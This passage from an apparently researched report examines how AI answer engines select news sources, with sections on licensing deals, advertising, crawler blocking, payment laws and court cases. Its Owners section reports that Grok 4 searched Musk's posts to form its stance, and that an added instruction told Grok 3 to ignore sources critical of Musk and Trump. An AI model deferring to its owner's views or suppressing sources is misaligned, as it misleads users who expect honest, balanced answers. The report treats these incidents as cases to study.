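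The *Guardian* has a contract with OpenAI and the BBC doesn't, but the BBC also blocks AI companies' crawlers, so its absence from ChatGPT's news sources is weak evidence that OpenAI promotes its partners. OpenAI said it respects the choice of publishers like the BBC to stay out, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. The BBC came first in AI Overviews, where it had no separate way to refuse, and in Perplexity, where its block seems not to have worked. The internet company Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using disguised crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity says it respects blocks and has told the outside crawler companies it works with to do the same.

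Two other results count against simple favouritism. An OpenAI contract can't explain why Gemini relied on the *Guardian* even more than ChatGPT did. The *Sun* appeared in only one ChatGPT answer in a hundred, even though its owner, News Corp, has a 2024 deal with OpenAI that covers it.

Access alone can distort the count. In an invented example, ten outlets are equally good. Four have deals and admit the crawler, while three of the six without deals block it. An engine that cites the seven available outlets equally often gives each a seventh (14.3%) of its citations. The licensed outlets therefore average 14.3%, but the unlicensed ones average 7.1% because half of them get none. The engine appears to favour licensed outlets two to one, even though it has no preference.

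*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* ran into the same difficulty with 2,100 questions drawn from BBC reports in February 2026. Its researchers warn that a system had a built-in advantage if its maker had a more permissive crawling agreement with the BBC. GPT-5 answered 85.0% correctly, while the best systems from Google, Anthropic and xAI scored between 90.4% and 95.6%. The BBC's block may account for some of that gap. It can't be decisive, though, since Gemini 3 Flash came top a few months after IPPR had found no BBC links in Gemini. (Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, which may have helped it.)

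Access explains less of the evidence from Germany. Axel Springer, which owns *Die Welt* and the tabloid *Bild*, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2023. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, a study by researchers in Hamburg, compared ChatGPT's ordinary website with its API, which software developers use to connect to it. The Decoder reports that the researchers collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions over five weeks. Springer's two sites supplied about 13% of the references on the website and 2% through the API. *Die Welt* ranked first on the website and 61st in the API.

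OpenAI runs both the website and the API, so Springer's willingness to admit its crawler can't fully explain the difference, unless the contract opens Springer's pages only to the website. The website favoured well-known news brands in general. Public broadcasters also made up 34.6% of sources there, against 12.2% through the API. But their share was less than three times as high on the website, while Springer's was more than six times as high. OpenAI hasn't said what causes the differences.

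A second German study, by the think tank Agora, put 675 prompts to five AI products. According to a summary by the public relations agency Fink & Fuchs, ChatGPT cited *Die Welt* more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined. The other four products each cited a public broadcaster most often. Agora suggests the Springer partnership as one possible reason. Favouritism would produce this pattern, but so would Springer admitting OpenAI's crawler and blocking the others.

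Giving Springer more prominence would also be consistent with the deal's stated purpose. OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* announced that the deal would add "recent and authoritative content" to ChatGPT. Readers might well welcome that content, but they would still want to know if a contract had helped put *Die Welt* in front of them.

Researchers could separate favouritism from access by following outlets through the signing of a deal. They would choose outlets that already let OpenAI's crawler read everything, and pair each with a similar outlet that also lets it in but never signs. They would then ask the same news questions for some weeks before and after the signing. If both groups start out in 8% of answers, and the signers rise to 12% while the others rise to 9%, the deal probably accounts for three points of the signers' four-point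 rise. Researchers could check this by putting the same questions to Gemini, because an OpenAI contract shouldn't change what Gemini cites.

This would require roughly 1,500 answers in each period to tell 8% from 11% reliably, and IPPR had at most 100 for each product. Researchers would also need to know when the publisher's material actually entered ChatGPT, which may be months after the press release. None of the studies above was designed this way, though Zhou and colleagues' before-and-after analysis of crawler blocks shows that outsiders can do something similar.

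Companies that sell advice on getting cited have published much larger counts. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) covers 129.3 million citations from June 2026. Publishers that had signed only with OpenAI got 112% more citations per cited page on ChatGPT than unlicensed publishers did. They also got 45% more on other companies' products, where the contract should make no difference, presumably because of the kind of publisher that gets a contract. The rest of the ChatGPT advantage might come from the contract and is worth investigating, but it may not apply to news. Dated news articles made up only 5.1% of the licensed publishers' citations, and most of the rest were lists of best products, buying guides and reviews.

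Early on, a contract with OpenAI didn't guarantee that ChatGPT would cite a publisher accurately. The Decoder's *ChatGPT search provides inaccurate sources even for OpenAI partner publishers* reports a 2024 Tow Center test in which ChatGPT gave wrong or partly wrong source information for 153 of 200 quotations, including some from OpenAI's partners.

### Advertising

OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly, reaching a revenue rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

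OpenAI has described how it chooses the ads in ChatGPT. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, and the system auctions the ad space. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the ad system runs separately from the one that writes the replies. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations of its context, then looks for matching ads.

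The ad system therefore reads the conversation, but this description shows no way for an ad to affect the text of the answer. That supports OpenAI's promise that ads never influence answers, though the separation also has an engineering purpose, which is to keep a slow or broken ad service from delaying a reply. It can't rule out slower kinds of influence, such as a company training its models to give answers that lead towards shopping.

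OpenAI also promises to keep ads away from politics, which requires a person or a model to decide what counts as political. A question about the Millbrook council's delay surely does, but one about when the bridge will reopen may not, and an ad for a car-hire firm could appear under the answer. The topic seems even less political if the answer describes the closure as "essential maintenance".

OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) says the company is developing ways to understand "brand suitability", the industry's term for whether an advertiser is happy with what its ad appears beside. Newspapers already face this problem, because many advertisers avoid grim stories. The more likely danger for news in ChatGPT is neglect, because a company that earns nothing from conversations about politics has less reason to spend money on getting them right.

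The studies cited here found no evidence of advertisers changing news answers, but none of them tested for it. Researchers could do so by asking ChatGPT the same questions about a few hundred companies before and after the companies start to advertise, and checking whether the answers become more favorable.

Commerce can also affect an answer without anyone buying an ad. Researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre simulated the searches of people drawn to conspiracy theories and found that Google's AI summaries tended to feature more commercial results. One summary cited an Amazon page selling a book by a prominent conspiracy theorist. A shop gains from a citation much as a newspaper does, even if nobody paid Google for it.

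### Owners

The best-documented cases of an owner's influence involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok 3's standing instructions included one to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line, and a co-founder said an employee had added it without asking anyone.

In July 2025, people who asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians could see it search for Musk's posts before it replied. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own, reasoned that it was xAI's product, and so looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the model's instructions again.

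If both explanations are true, Musk ordered neither incident, but they are still not very reassuring. By xAI's own account, one employee could change which sources Grok used for everybody, and a model could come to defer to its owner without being told to. Outsiders learned of these cases because they could see Grok's instructions in one and its searches in the other. They would have no such evidence if an owner influenced a model through its training.

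A lasting slant is much harder to show. *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen* (Fratzscher, 2026), written for the German research institute DIW, found that most chatbots gave balanced and well-founded political recommendations. Only SuperGrok, the version for paying subscribers, recommended the far-right party AfD. Musk had publicly backed the AfD before Germany's 2025 election. The match is striking, but it doesn't prove that he or anyone else at xAI arranged it. A model trained to be less cautious about taking sides, or trained on different material, might make the same recommendation.

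Recommending a party is also a different task from reporting the news. Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate*, from early 2025, found that Grok drew heavily on news media for its answers. A chatbot may report polling figures accurately from newspapers and still favour the party its owner supports when somebody asks how to vote. On this evidence, an owner's views have sometimes entered Grok's answers, but nobody has shown that they regularly change its account of the news.

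### Governments

State influence is easiest to prove where the law requires it. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". When the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, users found that it refused to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. DeepSeek had published the underlying model for anyone to use, and Perplexity soon released a version retrained to answer such questions. So at least part of the censorship was in the model itself, and a foreign company that adopted the model could import the censorship with it.

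Governments elsewhere have less direct means of influence. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A company that sells the same model to all its customers might adjust it for everyone to keep the government's business. That could plausibly influence news answers, but the audits described here didn't test for it, and the argument for it relies only on companies' incentives.

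### Searches that get no summary

A company can also influence what people learn by declining to answer. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes research by Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology. She analysed more than 17,000 results of political and news searches in Australia between April and June 2025. Nearly half included an AI Overview, although Google had suggested that it would limit them for hard news. Xu and colleagues found a much lower rate for politics a year later, but they used trending searches from one place in the United States.

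Weinbrand also classified the overviews by layout and tested which kinds of search produced each one. Searches about political issues tended to bring up long, structured explanations, often without prominent source links in the text, while searches for political news tended to bring up shorter ones. For some searches, most often about political figures and sensitive topics, Google showed only the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search." Users can't tell from the message whether reliable information was lacking, something had broken, or Google had chosen to avoid the subject.

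There is a good case for caution with AI overviews about elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. (The test's 90% failure rate also counts bias and choice of sources, which are much more open to argument.) States United's *AI and Elections* notes that a voter who gets another state's rules may miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place. Forum AI tested chatbots, not overviews, but the risk is similar. Google users who get no summary still have the list of links, and in Agarwal and Sen's experiment people clicked on more links when the summary was removed. Newsrooms may therefore benefit when Google shows no summary.

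It is still an editorial choice. White called Mr. Gates a gatekeeper even though he had good reasons for much of what he threw away. The choice may also treat people unequally. Renascence's *Google AI Overviews on Elections Found Inconsistent, Narrow* (2026) reports that the German group AlgorithmWatch audited 4,480 election-related searches and found that overviews appeared inconsistently and sometimes favoured one framing over another. If Google summarises one candidate's record but only lists links for a rival's, voters see the two treated differently, even if Google made both decisions out of caution.

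Google can also change how it treats a whole subject. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, so a change in the queries can't explain the steep rise in overviews for their Covid searches. Both decisions may have been sensible, but someone at Google made them for everyone who searches.

Caution is a good reason for Google to leave out the summary, but not for failing to explain why, since a message saying that Google doesn't summarise searches about candidates wouldn't mislead anyone about a polling place.

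### Propaganda sites as sources

Outsiders with no contract with an AI company or power over it can still get their claims into its chatbot's answers by publishing pages for the chatbot to find. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. Basic Thinking (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of cases, and that seven of the ten cited the network's articles as sources.

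NewsGuard got the 33% by asking about stories the network was known to push, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary questions. It is also out of date. When NewsGuard and NPR tested chatbots in August 2026, the chatbots debunked most of the foreign falsehoods put to them.

The two German studies are more troubling in one respect, because they found the network's pages in answers to everyday requests for news. In Agora's test, as Fink & Fuchs summarise it, Claude repeatedly cited the network without distinguishing it from legitimate news organisations. When the Hamburg researchers asked for a wide range of sources, ChatGPT's website listed 1.9 times as many sites as before, according to The Decoder, and the additions included a Pravda site and some addresses that didn't exist. A reader who sees such a link beside a claim will probably take it as support.

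That result complicates the case for a law requiring answers to draw on more sources, since propaganda sites would be among the first to benefit. They probably have the best chance of being cited on subjects that few others cover. A false story about the war in Ukraine has to compete with reports from hundreds of newsrooms, while one about the Millbrook bridge would compete only with the *Courier*, a rewritten agency report and a notice from the council, or just the last two if the *Courier* had blocked the crawler.

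## Whether refusal, licensing and payment laws give publishers bargaining power

If the *Courier* blocks an answer engine's crawler, its editor presumably hopes the company will pay to regain access. Whether the company pays depends on how well each side would do without a deal, which economists call its outside option.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the *Courier* and the national news site each earn $10,000 a year from readers who arrive through one company's search engine and chatbot. Each can let the company use its pages for free or refuse. If only one refuses, the company uses the other's version of the bridge story. The outlet that refused then earns $7,000, and the other earns $12,000. If both refuse, the company has no version to use, and we assume it agrees to pay each a $5,000 fee, which raises each outlet's income to $15,000. The table lists the *Courier*'s income first.

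| | National site stays open | National site refuses |
|---|---|---|
| *Courier* stays open | $10,000 / $10,000 | $12,000 / $7,000 |
| *Courier* refuses | $7,000 / $12,000 | $15,000 / $15,000 |

The *Courier* loses $3,000 by refusing if the national site stays open, but gains $3,000 if the site refuses too. So the paper should refuse only if it trusts the site to do the same. The company can undermine that trust by privately offering the national site $6,000 to stay open, which is $4,000 less than the $10,000 in fees it would otherwise pay the two publishers. The site then makes $18,000, and the *Courier* is left with $7,000.

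The company might also respond to a joint refusal by doing without news. If losing the deal would leave each publisher with $5,000, refusing together is better than staying open only when the chance of payment is above 50%. Publishers that agree to refuse together, or agree on a price, also risk breaking competition law, which generally treats such agreements between rivals as a cartel. An American bill to exempt them, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, stalled in Congress in 2022.

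### Payment laws before AI

In August 2013, Germany gave press publishers an exclusive right over search engines' use of their articles for a year after publication, apart from single words and very short extracts. In October 2014, Google announced that it would show only headlines, without extracts or pictures, for the publishers demanding payment through a joint collecting society. Most promptly let Google use the extracts for free. Axel Springer refused for four of its sites, including *Die Welt*. After two weeks, it reported that visits from Google's search results had fallen by almost 40% and visits from Google News by almost 80%, and it too allowed free use. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that the German right was unenforceable because Germany had not notified the European Commission of the draft law.

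To stop publishers from undercutting each other, Spain gave them a right to payment from aggregators under a law that took effect in January 2015. Publishers could not waive this right, so none could offer headlines for free. Google closed Google News in Spain, which reduced readership, particularly for small outlets. It reopened the service in 2022, after Spain adopted EU rules that let each publisher negotiate its own terms.

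Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gives press publishers a two-year right over the online use of their publications, with exceptions for links and very short extracts. France applied it first, in October 2019, and Google responded as it had in Germany, showing extracts only for publishers that allowed this for free. This time the competition authority intervened, ordering Google in April 2020 to negotiate in good faith and not to change how publishers' pages appeared during the talks. It fined Google €500 million in 2021 for disobeying, and €250 million in 2024 for breaking later commitments, partly because Google had used publishers' work for its chatbot without telling them. By then Google had signed with about 280 French publishers. They had much the same right as the German publishers, but the authority had stopped Google from simply dropping their extracts instead of negotiating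 payment.

European authorities are still using these powers, now mostly against Meta, which owns Facebook. Euronews' *French watchdog warns Meta over 'serious harm' to publishers* (2026) reports that the French authority ordered Meta to resume payment talks in July 2026 after Meta's earlier deals expired. Il Giornale's *Fieg* (2026) reports that in October Meta lost its challenge to the Italian regulator's rules on fair compensation.

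Australia's 2021 bargaining code relied on the threat of arbitration. If the government designated a platform under the code and the platform could not agree with a publisher, each side would submit a price and an arbitrator would have to pick one. This discourages extreme demands, because the arbitrator will probably choose the other side's figure. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, and Facebook blocked news there for about a week, until the government softened the code. The government never designated either company, but both then signed deals with publishers, which the former head of the competition regulator estimated at more than A$200 million a year in total.

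The code was weak because it applied only to platforms that carried news. In March 2024, Meta said it would not renew its Australian deals, and if the government had designated it, Meta could have avoided the code by dropping news altogether. The government therefore announced a successor in December 2024, the News Bargaining Incentive. It charges large search and social media platforms whether or not they carry news, but they can reduce the charge by paying publishers. In the bargaining example, a charge like this makes a joint refusal safer because the company no longer saves money by doing without news. The 2024 plan did not name standalone chatbots.

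Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required dominant platforms to negotiate with news outlets, with final-offer arbitration if talks failed. Meta carried out its threat to leave. It started removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August and had not restored it two years later. According to the Media Ecosystem Observatory, Canadian outlets lost 85% of their engagement on the two services in the first year. Google also threatened to remove news, but agreed in November 2023 to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to a single collective that divides the money among outlets. In return, it did not have to bargain with each outlet. The government had earlier estimated that Google might owe C$172 million.

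### How much Google needs the news

Google has tried to show that it could drop news in Europe too. For about two and a half months from late 2024, it removed European news publishers from the results of 1% of its users in eight EU countries. Google reported in March 2025 that usage among these people was less than 1% lower than among others, and that it detected no change in its advertising revenue. It had planned to include France, but magazine publishers there obtained a court order against the test.

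Publishers' and journalists' organisations objected that Google had designed the test, run it on its own service and released the results while negotiating over payment. The test's length is also a problem, because people who find fewer news reports on Google for ten weeks may blame a lack of news, and they would probably take longer than that to stop going to Google for news. The test also could not show what would happen if the public knew that Google had dropped the press, since 99% of users could still find press reports there.

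Still, the result is plausible, because few advertisers bid on searches about the news. It is harder to reconcile with Canada, where Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year although it could have stopped carrying news, as Meta did. The payment may have been for good relations with the government, or to avoid encouraging stricter laws elsewhere, as much as for news. If so, much of the bargaining power in Canada came from governments and little from publishers.

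### Whether an answer engine can do without one more newspaper

AI companies may need news more than Facebook did, because a chatbot that can't report yesterday's events looks out of date. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, made this argument in November 2026, writing that publishers able to block crawlers have "a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need the press to answer questions about the news.

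The competition scholar Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, replies that Szpunar never asked what each side loses if talks fail. Schrepel argues that only Google can wait, because a publisher that blocks Google's crawler may vanish from the search engine that brings most of its readers, while Google can base its answer on another newspaper. Szpunar himself had noted that blocking could affect a site's place in search.

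Schrepel's argument is the more convincing one for most national stories. The BBC blocks OpenAI's crawler, yet in IPPR's test ChatGPT still answered British news questions, relying heavily on the *Guardian*. Minici and colleagues also estimate that news accounts for at most 5% of chatbot queries, so chatbots would keep most of their uses even if every newspaper refused access. However, the search problem Schrepel raises applies mainly to Google. A publisher can block OpenAI without affecting its place in Google's results, and Google's new setting, together with Britain's opt-out rule, may weaken the link between AI access and search placement at Google too.

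There are also signs that AI has made news more valuable to Meta, which once wanted to be rid of it. Meta still had no news on Facebook in Canada in 2025. In March 2026, according to Davies (2026) in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, it agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years. Meta's AI assistant, Muse, is entering new countries. Users in each one ask it about local news, sport and politics, but a company can need news in general without needing any particular newspaper.

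The *Courier*'s exclusive on the bridge gives it leverage only until the agency rewrites the story. After that, keeping the story from answer engines would require the agency and all its clients to refuse as well, and they have their own contracts to consider.

### Three ways of paying

In the simplest kind of licensing deal, the AI company pays a fixed fee for access over several years, however often it uses the material. Davies reports that an executive at the magazine publisher People Inc. described its contract with Meta as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". The publisher gets predictable income, but nothing extra if its work appears in ten times as many answers as expected. Some contracts cover training as well as live answers, including the *New York Times*'s agreement with Amazon, according to Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*.

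Under payment per use, a publisher's income rises and falls with demand. Reach, which owns the *Mirror* and the *Express*, signed such a deal with Amazon in 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). Income also depends heavily on what counts as a use. A company might pay each time its crawler fetches a page, or only when the page contributes to an answer. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, cites a finding by the firm AirOps that only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieves reaches its final answers. If that rate held for the *Courier*, the price per page used in an answer would have to be nearly seven times the price per fetch to bring in the same money. Pachal adds that pages an engine reads but doesn't cite can still shape the answer, so the narrower measure leaves some useful work unpaid.

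In a marketplace, an intermediary sets up the terms, meters the use and collects the money, so a small publisher doesn't have to negotiate with each AI company. TollBit, which charges crawlers for access, says its technology is on more than 7,000 publisher sites. Cloudflare switched from charging per crawl to paying per use in July 2026, and Google and Microsoft are testing similar schemes. Marketplaces are the arrangement most open to a paper like the *Courier*, but the prices could be very low. Exa, a company that crawls the web and sells the results to AI developers, charges $1 for 1,000 pages of full text. If the *Courier* charged that and kept all of it, an AI company would have to fetch the bridge story four million times to cover the story's $4,000 cost. Exa's price isn't a licence fee, and a publisher with exclusive facts might well get more, though probably not enough to pay for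 reporting in a town the size of Millbrook.

### Who has a contract

The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that the consultant Rob Kelly had logged 99 AI licensing deals by September 2026, and that training was becoming less common in them. Companies increasingly want articles they can use in live answers. Google may be an exception, since MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) says the company has sought wider permissions that would include training.

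OpenAI has signed about 20 deals with publishers and faces about as many lawsuits, by Tobitt's count. The publishers that benefit are mostly those with famous names, large archives and the money to sue. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) finds that local papers, regional broadcasters, Indigenous media and publishers in languages other than English are "effectively absent" from the market. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of an independent Australian publisher, complains that the rest of the industry treats News Corp's contract with OpenAI as normal when it is an exception.

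Even a licensing contract may bring fewer readers than publishers hoped. Brookings reports that users of AI products once clicked through to publishers with deals much more often than to others, but that this advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025, as click rates fell to about a sixth of their earlier level. OtterlyAI and PressRanger found that licensed publishers still got extra citations in June 2026, which is compatible with the Brookings finding because users can see a citation without clicking on it.

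In late 2026, several people in the industry said that large deals were slowing down. Pachal quotes a publishing executive at a London meeting who said talks with AI companies had all but stopped, and a consultant who considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed. These are impressions, and people who can't get a contract have reason to think that nobody can. A month later, Davies reported that Condé Nast had signed a multi-year deal with Meta. This can still fit with a slowdown, because a consultant quoted by Davies thinks Meta wants Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism for shopping features. AI companies may still be buying content but have less interest in another general newspaper.

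In response, the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Telegraph*, the BBC and Sky News launched a coalition called SPUR in February 2026 to agree common standards for licensing. More than 40 members joined in October, including the *New York Times*. Shared standards make it harder for an AI company to play publishers off against each other over terms such as credit and record-keeping. The standards don't commit anyone to refuse, so the national site in the example could adopt all of them and still take the private $6,000.

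### What blocking did to publishers' own traffic

Publishers are still far from jointly refusing AI crawlers. About a quarter of the thousand most popular websites restrict them, compared with about a tenth of the top million, according to research cited in *When Search Eats the Web* (2026). Newspapers block them far more often than other sites do, and an early study suggests that blocking hurt some newspapers.

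In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman followed 30 large newspaper sites, 24 of which started blocking AI crawlers at different times, mostly in the second half of 2023. They compared the change in visits to each blocker with the change at newspapers that hadn't blocked yet or never did. Within six weeks of blocking, sites had about 7% fewer visits than the comparison implied they would have had without it. Three separate traffic datasets gave nearly the same figure, and one counts only visits by people, so the drop wasn't just lost crawler traffic.

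The result is less certain than the similar figures make it look. Only one source shows a fall clearly larger than chance could produce, and after about 20 weeks the estimate was no longer distinguishable from zero. When Zhao and Berman extended the study to the 500 largest news sites, the loss was concentrated in the top 50. Sites ranked 101 to 500 showed a small gain that could easily be due to chance.

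The study's explanation is its weakest point. Chatbots sent publishers hardly any visitors in 2023, so losing those visitors can't explain a 7% fall in traffic. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blockers less often and people then forgot to visit them. But blocking a training crawler doesn't remove anything an existing model has learned, and it's hard to see how ChatGPT could have stopped mentioning a newspaper within six weeks. The researchers did rule out some alternatives. Traffic wasn't already falling before the blocks, and 19 of the 24 sites made no other change to their robots.txt files around that time. When the researchers assigned the blocks random dates instead, the effect disappeared. So large newspapers probably did lose traffic when they blocked the crawlers, though the cause may not be the one the researchers propose.

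Their main estimates also end in May 2024, before AI Overviews and ChatGPT's current search. Zhou and colleagues found that publishers that blocked lost Perplexity visits. The cause of that loss is clearer, but the loss is tiny for most papers. Neither result shows that blocking would hurt the *Courier*, but it probably wouldn't give the paper bargaining power either.

Zhao and Berman also looked at job advertisements, which bear on the argument that AI will shrink reporting. They found that the share of advertisements for editorial staff rose. That is mildly reassuring, though advertised jobs may not be filled, and large newspapers are best able to keep hiring.

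### What the courts may settle

A lawsuit can give a publisher bargaining power that it lacks in the market, because a company facing large damages has a reason to settle. Tobitt reports that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* ended its suit against OpenAI in 2026 by signing a commercial agreement. These are the main cases still open to publishers in North America and the EU.

| Case | Stage | What it would settle |
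|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* and others v. OpenAI and Microsoft, United States | Judge weighing motions to decide fair use without a trial | Whether companies may train models on news without permission |
| *New York Times*, CNN and others v. Perplexity, United States | About six suits filed by June 2026 | Whether a live answer may draw on fetched articles without a licence |
| Penske Media v. Google, United States | Filed September 2025 | Whether Google may tie a place in search to use in AI Overviews |
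| Five Canadian news organisations v. OpenAI, Ontario | In November 2025 the court accepted that it could hear the case | How Canada's narrower copyright exceptions apply to AI |
| Like Company v. Google, EU Court of Justice | Adviser's opinion on November 3, 2026; judgment to come | When a chatbot's answer infringes the press publishers' right |
| Danish publishers' collective v. OpenAI, Denmark | Filed by June 2026 | Whether one body can enforce the rights of many publishers |

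The American case depends on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission, based partly on whether the copy harms the market for the original. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes how OpenAI published extracts from 20 supportive filings, including one by the US government. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports the publishers' reply that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles.

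The publishers gained some useful evidence in September. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, writing that AI products are "largely substitutive" and an "existential threat" to publishers. But people stop visiting a newspaper because of the answers ChatGPT gives, and it doesn't follow that training the model caused the loss. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has asked to file a brief arguing that training was probably fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

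If the judge agreed with Wikimedia, OpenAI would win the argument over its past training, but publishers would keep a claim over the use that AI companies now mostly want to license. A broad win for OpenAI would hurt publishers more, because AI companies have been paying them in large part to avoid lawsuits.

The European case began when a Hungarian website reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the summary described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water. None of this was in the article, and a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

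In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) proposes to the court that such an answer infringes the publishers' right under Article 15 if the chatbot got round a paywall or a block on crawlers, or if the answer follows the article's way of telling the story so closely that readers can do without the original. The facts in an article remain free to use. He rejects Google's argument that a publisher who leaves articles open has agreed to their use in chatbots. But he doubts that the dolphin summary infringes, and he considers training on news generally lawful unless the publisher has opted out.

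If the judges follow him, a European publisher's block would have legal force, whereas a robots.txt file is only a request. That would be a real gain for any paper willing to block. But even if Millbrook were in Europe, it wouldn't help the *Courier* against an engine that took the five-month delay from the agency's open report and reworded it.

The competition cases address Google's control of search, which copyright law does not. Penske argues that Google uses this control to make publishers supply content for AI Overviews without payment, and the European Commission has been investigating similar conduct since December 2025. A ruling against Google would let publishers refuse the overviews without losing their search results, but Google could still use another newspaper's content instead.

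### Whether payment entrenches the strongest

Brookings argues that the licensing market will entrench the companies that already dominate it. Traffic losses push publishers towards licensing, and the biggest AI companies increasingly run the systems that handle licensing payments. Google and Microsoft, for example, make AI products that replace visits to publishers' sites, and are also building marketplaces that pay publishers for the lost visits. Brookings discloses that both companies are donors. Publishers with contracts can afford more journalists and better lawyers, which helps them win the next contract.

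High private fees also protect the large AI companies from competition. Meta can pay News Corp up to $50 million a year, but a new company with $5 million in revenue can't pay even one such fee. It will have to do without the best newspapers or use their articles without a license and risk being sued.

Defenders of payment can answer much of this by proposing collective licensing, in which one body negotiates for many publishers and divides the income, as music rights organisations have long done for songwriters. As long as the national site stays in the collective, it can't take a private $6,000 and leave the *Courier* behind. Canada's collective pays publishers according to the hours their journalists work, not how well known they are, and caps broadcasters' shares. A paper with six reporters therefore gets about as much per reporter as a chain with 600, though most of the money still goes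 to large employers.

A statutory licence goes further by letting every AI company use the material at a rate set by a regulator. Brookings notes that a European Parliament study recommends one for training. The rate could also protect small AI companies. As an invented example, if it were 1% of revenue, the company with $5 million would pay $50,000, and one with $50 billion would pay $500 million. If that $500 million were divided equally among 40,000 journalists' employers at $12,500 per journalist, the *Courier* would receive $50,000 for four reporters, enough for a dozen investigations like the one into the bridge. A small paper might therefore prefer a share in a common pool to the right to negotiate alone.

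Under a compulsory statutory licence, a publisher can't keep its work out of an engine that garbles it. Brookings therefore prefers a scheme that lets publishers leave and make their own deals. But the most valuable publishers have the most reason to leave, and if they did, the scheme would lose much of the work AI companies want to pay for. A fund that depends on one or two technology companies is also fragile, as Australian publishers learned when Meta declined to renew its deals. And a government that sets the licence rate gains some influence over the papers that depend on the money.

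European law may limit how far such laws can go. In a second opinion, on Belgium's system of supervised negotiations, Advocate General Szpunar accepts that a country may oversee the talks and make platforms hand over the information needed to work out a price. But in his view, publishers must remain free to refuse or to license for nothing, and neither side may be forced to sign (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). Platforms can take advantage of the freedom to license for nothing. Google asked German publishers to do so in 2014, and Axel Springer gave in after two weeks.

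## What transparency, publisher control and redress can achieve

A British rule is meant to make refusing Google less damaging than it was for Axel Springer, at least where AI is concerned. On June 3, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI answers without losing their place in ordinary search. It was the CMA's first order under a 2024 law on companies with "strategic market status", which roughly means lasting power over a digital market that many others depend on. The CMA had given Google that status in search the previous October.

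### What the British orders require

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) defines a publisher as anyone who puts content on the web, so the order protects a garden centre as much as the *Courier*. Publishers can withhold pages from the training of Google's models and from grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and products outside search such as Gemini. The CMA's draft did not cover fine-tuning (adjusting a trained model with further material) for the models behind the search features. Newspapers objected that Google could then fine-tune those models on pages it could no longer use for grounding, and the final version also covers fine-tuning.

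Google doesn't have to remove anything a model has already learned. It can also keep using open datasets that contain withheld pages, on the reasoning that anyone else can use them. A newspaper that opts out therefore gains more control over its future stories than over its archive.

Google must not use the refusal as a ranking signal or to change how it displays the site's ordinary results. The order covers answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based, so that a British paper that opts out doesn't lose readers to foreign rivals that can't opt out. Another clause addresses the fear that Google might retaliate by ranking a site lower in other countries.

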